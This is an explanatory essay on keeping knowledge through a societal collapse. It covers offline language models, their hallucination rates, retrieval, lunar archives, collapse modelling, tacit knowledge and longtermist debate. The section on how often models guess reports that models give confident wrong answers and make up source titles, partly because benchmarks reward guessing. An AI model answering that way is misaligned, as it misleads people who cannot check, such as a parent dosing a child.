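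Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, but apparently not at storing facts. Li tested 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download, released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in size went with a rise of about 16 percentage points in the share of questions answered correctly, but newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. Better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but it can't reduce the number of bits needed to store the founding year of an obscure museum. Size is therefore still the main consideration when choosing a model as a store of facts in late 2026.

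### Keeping a model for emergencies

The software developer Simon Willison keeps several open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. He compares them to a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" (Willison, 2025). In Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet*, an emergency worker recommends packing a language model along with a water filter. Off the Grid Vault puts a small model on a 512-gigabyte drive with Wikipedia, 75,000 medical articles, maps and army survival manuals. otterdays' *Offline survival* describes Project NOMAD, a free program that turns an ordinary PC into a similar offline library.

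The main requirement is memory, because the whole model has to fit in it to run at a reasonable speed. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports in *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) that, at 4 bits per parameter, Alibaba's Qwen model with 4 billion parameters needs about 3 gigabytes and the one with 9 billion needs about 6. A good phone or an ordinary laptop can therefore run them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* includes versions for phones and for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

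The more capable Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. By the same ratio, it would need roughly 18 gigabytes, so a laptop should have at least 24. Willison (2026), who runs it on his own laptop, called it "truly astonishing" because it scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on a general test of ability.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory, since it has to read every active parameter once for each token. At 4 bits, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second can therefore produce at most

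100 / 13.5 ≈ 7 tokens per second

and an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, takes over a minute. If the laptop draws 50 watts while it works, the answer uses about one watt-hour. A 100-watt solar panel that collects 400 watt-hours on a sunny day could supply several hundred such answers, ignoring losses in the battery. But many current models write out long chains of reasoning first. A reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take over 20 minutes and about 20 watt-hours.

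Some newer models need far less energy per answer because they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, which makes it up to nine times as fast as the 27-billion-parameter model on the same laptop. It still needs enough memory for all 35 billion. The owner also has to store a program that can run the model, since the parameters do nothing by themselves.

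### How often models guess

A model that has not stored a fact can still produce a fluent answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Artificial Analysis, where they work, publishes two main results for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The guessing rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, covers only the remaining questions:

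guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of such questions and its Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. All three models run in data centres, so a blackout that reached either the user or the servers would make them unusable.

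Models small enough for a home computer score much lower on accuracy. The next table converts the published results into shares of all questions. The figures for Qwen3.8 come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Those for Gemini are calculated from its net score of 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
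|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3 GB | 13% | 70% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 GB | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | About 18 GB | 17% | 24% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Hosted | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The first two models took an earlier version of the test, before Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so their results are only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, the 27-billion-parameter model is clearly safer to keep, because it declines to answer far more often. When the 9-billion-parameter model gives a definite answer to a question of this difficulty, it is right only about one time in six, compared with about two in five for the larger model.

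A program that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate is not enough by itself. Li found that letting models reason before answering raised their accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average and did not help with the most obscure facts. In *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), two models that fit on a laptop matched GPT-5 on general ability but had far worse net scores for knowledge.

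Models guess partly because of how developers measure them. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a model that always guesses gets the best score, as Artificial Analysis (2025) points out. Developers can train a model to decline more often, and the results for Gemini suggest that such a model can still answer many questions.

The questions in the test are much harder than most that people would ask in an emergency. Li sorted facts into seven levels of obscurity and used a model with about 7 billion parameters to set the upper limit of the second level. The advice to boil unsafe water appears in so many documents that even a small model should give it correctly. Details are more dangerous, because a wrong dose of medicine for a child looks exactly like a correct one, and a reader with no other source cannot tell them apart.

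### Why an answer needs a source

A checksum can verify that a model's file has not changed, but not that the model's answers are true. Training uses millions of documents to adjust the same parameters, and normally keeps no record of which ones contributed to an answer. If a user asks for a source, the model may name a book, but the title may be made up. Losing the source is serious for a historian even when the answer is right, because a record's value often depends on who wrote it and when.

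LOCKSS finds errors by comparing copies, but this doesn't work for copies of a single language model, because they all contain the same errors about obscure facts. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence that an answer is correct. Li found that separately trained models rarely give the same wrong answer to a question about a rare fact, while models that share parameters often do. However, separately trained models have usually learned from many of the same web pages, so they can repeat errors that were common there.

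It is safer to store the documents and use the model to search them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, works in four steps:

1. A program divides the documents into short passages and builds an index of them.
2. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages that match it best.
3. It gives the model those passages together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and names the passages it used, so the reader can open them and check.

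With retrieval, the model doesn't need to have stored the fact. Li cites research by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on little-known subjects where the models' own memory failed. A model can be poor at recalling facts but good at reasoning about text it is given. Qwen3.8 27B answers only 17% of the knowledge questions correctly, but it scores 82% on a test of reasoning about long documents.

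A parent who searches Wikipedia for "baby hot and floppy" may find nothing, but a language model can connect those words with meningitis and sepsis and bring up the right articles. It can also translate the articles or explain them in simpler language.

The program may still find the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. The same Qwen model scores only 23% on a test with long and disorganised medical records, so nobody should let it make a diagnosis when a doctor or nurse is available. But readers can catch many of these mistakes by checking the passage themselves, and they will still have the documents if the model stops working.

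### When the chips cannot be replaced

A solar storm would not harm a model on an unplugged laptop, and during a blackout of a few months the owner would mainly need a way to charge the battery. In a collapse that lasted decades, the file could survive as well as any other if people kept copying it to working drives, but running it would still take much more computing power than reading text. Almost any old phone can open an offline copy of Wikipedia from Kiwix, whereas a 27-billion-parameter model needs a fairly powerful computer.

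Modern chips come from a few very complex factories that rely on machines and chemicals from many countries. Survivors could not build such a factory for a long time, so they would have to use the computers they had. A processor may work for decades if it stays cool and dry, but batteries, fans, capacitors and soldered joints often fail earlier. People could take parts from broken machines, though this is harder with many recent laptops because their memory and storage are soldered to the main board.

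Nobody has good figures for how long a community could keep its computers going in this way. Suppose that half of the working machines fail every five years. A town that starts with 640 computers able to run a useful model would have

640 × 0.5^(30/5) = 10

left after 30 years. Its people could delay this by storing some of the machines unused, and they could switch to smaller models as the best computers failed. Each switch would leave them with a model that has stored fewer facts and probably makes more mistakes.

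A language model is useless without a computer. Its parameters could in theory be printed, but a 7-billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits would fill 2.8 million pages at 2,500 characters each. Producing a single token takes about 14 billion multiplications and additions, so a person doing one every second, day and night, would need about 440 years. A printed first-aid manual can be read without a computer, so survivors who have a working computer and printer should use the model to find the most useful passages in their stored documents, have someone knowledgeable check them, and print them while the machines still work.

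## A lunar backup and archives for rebuilding after collapse

Some archivists plan for a catastrophe much worse than the loss of computers, one that kills a large share of humanity and ends the society that kept the records. They argue that stored knowledge would help survivors rebuild sooner, or might let them rebuild when they otherwise would not. Some of their archives are on the Moon, and others would fit on a bookshelf.

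### A computer archive for a lunar base

In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), Ezell and colleagues proposed a large computer archive for a future lunar base. It would also record the events leading up to a disaster, so that later generations could avoid the same mistakes. Co-author Alexandre Lazarian compares it to an aircraft's black box in *The moon is the perfect spot for humanity's offsite backup* (2022). The team estimated how much data it would hold at first and how much new material would appear each year:

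| Material | At the start | Added each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million books | 60 TB | 6.7 TB |
| 84.5 million journal articles | 84.5 TB | 4 TB |
| 540,000 films | 1,080 TB | 30 TB |
| Genetic information | 8,700 TB | Not estimated |
| One month of satellite images | 750 TB | 9,000 TB |

The total is about 10.7 petabytes. Genetic information makes up four-fifths of it and is the roughest estimate. The team calculated it by multiplying the number of catalogued species by the size of the human genome, then by ten to allow for variation within each species.

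This data could be loaded before launch onto about 534 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, quote a price of about £1.2 million per kilogram for delivery to the Moon. If each disk weighs 0.7 kilograms, sending the disks alone would cost around £450 million.

A laser link from Earth would then supply new material. Ezell and colleagues write that a NASA experiment reached 622 megabits per second from the ground to the Moon. At that speed, sending the whole collection would take

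10.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 / (622 × 10⁶ bits/s) ≈ 138,000,000 s ≈ 4.4 years

which is longer than the "year or two" in *The moon is the perfect spot for humanity's offsite backup*. The real obstacle is that NASA's announcement of the 2013 experiment gives 622 megabits per second as the speed from the Moon to Earth. In the other direction it was 20, and the full transfer would take about 136 years. Updates are more manageable. New books, articles and films come to about 41 terabytes a year, and a 20-megabit link could carry 79 if clouds never interrupted it. The satellite images would not fit at either speed.

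Under the proposal, people or robots at the base would replace old equipment, so the archive could use ordinary storage. Most earlier plans for lunar archives relied on materials that last for millions of years. The archive is intended for the settlers, and the design includes no way to send data back to survivors on Earth.

This removes two hard problems, but the settlers would have to manage without Earth. An early base couldn't make its own disks and chips, so its spares would run out. Ezell and colleagues accept that the plan depends on how self-sufficient the settlement is. They also say engineers still have to develop the shielding and cooling for a large data store in space.

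The lander Odysseus carried a small commercial data storage unit to the Moon in February 2024. Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* calls the flight a proof of concept. The lander tipped over and went silent after a week, when the Sun set. Its builders had not designed it to survive the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks, according to *Private Odysseus moon lander reveals which Earth 'technosignatures' aliens might see*. A maintained archive would have to survive a lunar night every month.

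### Nickel libraries that need no maintenance

Odysseus also carried an archive that needs no power. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, sends pages and data to the Moon on thin sheets of nickel. In an interview with Scientific American, its founder, Nova Spivack, named a solar flare among the threats to civilisation and called the archive an insurance policy.

The Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library I (SpaceIL, 2019)* describes the first version, a 100-gram stack of 25 nickel discs the width of a DVD. The top disc has 1,500 pages readable with a 100× microscope, and three more have 20,000 pages each, readable at 1,000×. These pages include a picture dictionary and instructions for reading the other 21 discs. Those discs hold more than 100 gigabytes of digital data, including the text of English Wikipedia. To read the data, a finder would have to build something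 like a DVD player and a computer.

The foundation has sent three libraries. Astrobotic (2025), which builds lunar landers, lists two more landers that carried nickel archives with the same kind of engraving, and announces another archive for its own Griffin-1.

| Lander | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beresheet | April 2019 | Crashed on the Moon |
| Peregrine | January 2024 | Never reached the Moon and fell back to Earth |
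| Odysseus | February 2024 | Landed, but tipped over |
| Blue Ghost | March 2025 | Landed upright |
| Resilience | June 2025 | Crashed on the Moon |
| Griffin-1 | Planned for late 2026 | Had not launched by 16 November |

The last date comes from Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). Beresheet hit the surface at more than 3,000 kilometres per hour, according to *A Lunar Library*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the foundation bases its belief that the discs survived on expert advice and pictures taken from orbit, but nobody has examined them.

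Arch Mission Foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* projects that the library on Odysseus may last up to 5 billion years. This is hard to reconcile with the impact rates that Turchin and Denkenberger give. A 1-kilogram meteorite, with the energy of roughly 100 kilograms of TNT, should hit any 10-by-10-metre square about once in 25 million years, so a lander would face about 200 such impacts in 5 billion years. Turchin and Denkenberger recommend burying an archive several metres deep. They expect surface landers to last roughly 10 million years, though even that is far longer than any human reader is likely to need.

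Some of the contents may be unreadable much sooner. According to Arch Mission Foundation's *Featured Content*, private vaults in the libraries may be encrypted, and their owners would release the keys later, for example when they die. Those keys would be on Earth, where the catastrophe could destroy them.

### What survivors on Earth could use

A society that had lost spaceflight could not fetch the nickel discs, and the discs cannot transmit anything. By the time people could send a mission to find an object 12 centimetres across on the Moon, they would already have rebuilt most of the technology it describes. They might value it as history, but it could not have helped them recover.

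A lunar base could in principle broadcast its archive, though receiving the signal might be difficult. Odysseus had tipped over, so its main antenna did not point at Earth. NASA's *Odysseus and The Dish* describes how the 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia picked up its weak signals. A powerful, well-aimed transmitter could reach a much smaller dish, but survivors would still need electricity, a receiver and a computer. Turchin and Denkenberger call the broadcast "a weak idea" because if radio receivers survived on Earth, they could store the data themselves. They add that a transmitter built with current technology could not last more than several hundred years.

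Their own plan is for a case in which no humans survive. They imagine that another intelligent species might evolve in about 100 million years, find human DNA and records on the Moon, and bring humanity back. They admit that a single small disc would have a "minuscule" chance of achieving this. People living through a collapse would need an archive they could get to, and most of the useful proposals are for archives on Earth.

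### A model of collapse and recovery

In April 2026, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, published a simulation of how civilisations might collapse and recover. It follows an imaginary civilisation for 1,000 years. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year, while a stock of resources shrinks by an amount δ. The civilisation collapses if the resources run out or if a random disaster strikes. Three numbers describe what happens next:

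- c_f is the fraction of technological capability that survives the collapse.
- r_d is the time to rebuild, in years. The civilisation neither grows nor uses resources during this period.
- r_f is the fraction of the original resources, R₀, that the civilisation has when it starts again.

The scenario called "Living with the Land" is simple enough to work out by hand because it has no random disasters. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after

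600 / 2.5 = 240 years

It then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 10% of its original resources, or 60 units, which last only 24 years. Repeating this cycle gives 384 active years out of 1,000. The team's 200 runs, with slightly varied inputs, averaged 38% active time.

If r_f doubles to 20%, each new start lasts 48 years and the total rises to 480 active years. Halving the rebuilding time has the same effect, because the civilisation then gets about twice as many new starts, each lasting 24 years.

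Blanco and colleagues mention recovery kits, or collections of essential knowledge for rebuilding, only when discussing their results. They suggest that a kit would raise r_f. This is questionable, because r_f in the equations refills a stock of resources, and a book about mining cannot replace ore that has already been mined. A kit could more plausibly shorten the time to rebuild, if people could find and understand it.

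Lost knowledge seems to belong under c_f, since the paper gives poor "knowledge retention" as one reason for a low c_f. The team found that c_f had a negligible effect on the results, but this is because the level of technology in their model never affects how fast resources run out, how likely a disaster is or how long rebuilding takes. The finding is therefore not evidence that surviving knowledge is unimportant in reality.

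The team says that all the inputs are assumptions, chosen to fit ten imagined futures. In two of these, civilisation never collapses because the team set both resource use and the risk of disaster to zero. The model calculates how many times each civilisation collapses and the share of time it is active, which ranges from 38% to 100%. It also ranks the inputs by their effect, and r_f and δ usually matter most.

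The model assumes that recovery always happens after the set delay. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that an archive would do the most valuable thing it could, which is to make recovery possible when it would otherwise never happen.

### The case for a practical manual

The best-known guide to rebuilding after a collapse is *The Knowledge* (2014) by the British astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell. It is for survivors who can live for a while off what the old society left behind but will eventually have to grow and make everything themselves. Its chapters cover farming, materials, medicine, power and communication.

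Dartnell concentrates on knowledge that lets people skip steps. Doctors took thousands of years to learn that tiny organisms cause infections, but a reader can learn it from one sentence and start boiling water the same day. Dartnell gives a lot of space to soap, lime and glass because so many other things depend on them. With glass, for instance, survivors could build the microscopes they would need to read a Rosetta Disk.

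A good manual also has an advantage over an encyclopaedia because it puts tasks in a workable order and starts with materials that a person can find nearby. Wikipedia's long articles on steel mostly explain what steel is and where it came from, and they are written for readers who can buy tools.

Dartnell acknowledges that people are far from being able to make everyday things themselves. He cites the designer Thomas Thwaites, who tried to build a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. Even with libraries, experts and shops to help him, Thwaites spent nine months and more than £1,000 on the toaster, and it worked for about five seconds when he plugged it into the mains.

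### Skills that the books leave out

The main objection to recovery kits is that much practical skill is tacit knowledge. People pass it on by practice, and written records do not fully capture it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Panigrahy (2018), in *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?*, argues that a society has a technology only if it can build it. If people read the instructions for something and still can't make it, part of the knowledge is missing. He adds that unused skills fade even when someone has written them down.

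A 1974 study by the British sociologist Harry Collins provides good evidence for this. He looked at laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded by using written sources alone, and every successful team had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

The United States government had the same problem with Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76 nuclear warhead. It made the material in the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the original process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The difficulties added $69 million to the cost and delayed the work by at least a year.

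Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account in 2009, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Engineers had built a new plant and followed the historical process, but the results were unreliable. They eventually discovered that the process depended on a condition the original workers had never recorded because they did not know it mattered. Modern methods had changed that condition without anyone noticing.

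Better records would have solved only part of the problem. An archive can preserve only what its writers know, and these writers had not known why their method worked. The engineers found the answer by experiment, with laboratories, a large budget and an intact country around them, none of which survivors of a collapse would have.

But Fogbank is an extreme example, because secrecy kept the number of people who had ever made it very small. Millions of people know how to grow wheat, weld steel or deliver a baby. Unless a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, many of them would survive and could teach others, and manuals would help them with whatever they had forgotten. The objection is much stronger for advanced industries such as chip-making, where manuals could not replace the thousands of specialists who each know a small part of the process.

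To improve a manual, its writers could give each chapter to people who have never done the task, watch where they fail and rewrite those steps. This would catch much of what experts forget to mention, but not conditions the task depends on that nobody has noticed.

### The backup that already exists on paper

Libraries already hold most of what a recovery kit would contain. The International Federation of Library Associations counts more than 2.5 million libraries worldwide, most of them in schools. Suppose that a standard chemistry textbook is in 5,000 of them and that each copy has only one chance in a thousand of surviving. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

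1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and about five copies would probably remain. Total loss of basic science, medicine and engineering is therefore very unlikely while people and buildings survive in many countries.

Paper libraries are much weaker on recent work. Many journals have had no printed edition for years, and companies keep their designs and production records on their own computers. A catastrophe could therefore cause a digital dark age without a general loss of knowledge, leaving survivors with good textbooks from the 1990s but very little from the 2020s.

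Finding the right book could also be difficult. In October 2023 criminals attacked the British Library's computers. The books were unharmed, but readers had to wait until January 2024 to search the main catalogue online. In a large library without power, someone looking for a way to treat cholera might have to search miles of shelves. A short manual would help even if the library already held every fact in it.

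A solar storm alone would probably not cause the kind of collapse that these archives are for. Even during the long American blackout forecast by Lloyd's, most of the world would still have electricity. Such a blackout could kill many people by shutting down water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries. But engineers, factories and governments outside the affected area could still send help. People inside it would have more use for printed instructions on water, sanitation and medicine than for a guide to reinventing metalworking.

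The danger would be greater if the storm struck during a major war or a pandemic, when other countries could not help. Nobody has reliably estimated how likely that combination is.

### What longtermist writers say

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities. If humanity could last for millions of years, a permanent collapse would cost far more than the lives lost at the time, so even a small improvement in the chance of recovery could be very valuable. The risk of a permanent collapse is

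P = p × q

where p is the chance of a collapse and q is the chance that civilisation never recovers from it. Suppose that p is 1% and q is 10%, so that P is 0.1%. An archive that reduced q by a tenth would lower P to 0.09%. Preventing a tenth of all collapses would lower it by exactly the same amount, but it would also save the people whom those collapses would have killed. An archive therefore has to be cheaper or easier than prevention to be the better choice.

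Many longtermist writers think q is low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that agriculture and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, and that survivors would have ruins and records to learn from. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), expects recovery even after a catastrophe that killed most people. He worries more about fuel, because earlier generations used up much of the easily reached coal. A manual couldn't replace that coal, but it could explain how to make charcoal or build a water turbine.

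If they are right, archives can do little for the long-term future because little risk remains to be removed. Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion about underground refuges in a 2015 paper in *Futures*. He argued that in most scenarios, either enough people would survive elsewhere or the refuge would not be enough to save anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger, who favour lunar archives, also think that human survivors could probably reconstruct most of civilisation by themselves. They do not claim that their plan is a better use of money than preventing catastrophes.

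Others want some effort to go into recovery because prevention can fail. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg argued in 2020 that humanity needs several layers of defence against extinction: preventing disasters, stopping them from spreading and surviving them. A layer that few people have worked on may offer easy improvements. In his book, Ord likewise recommends research into what could prevent recovery and how to make it more likely.

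A complete archive could also do harm, because it would help survivors rebuild weapons as well as hospitals. Ezell and colleagues hope that a record of the disaster would make later generations more careful about which technologies they develop first, but it could not guarantee this.

The best argument for simple archives on Earth is their low cost. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that adding a payload of up to 1 kilogram to a planned Moon mission would cost around $1 million. At $20 each, the same money would buy 50,000 printed manuals, enough to put one in about an eighth of the world's public libraries.
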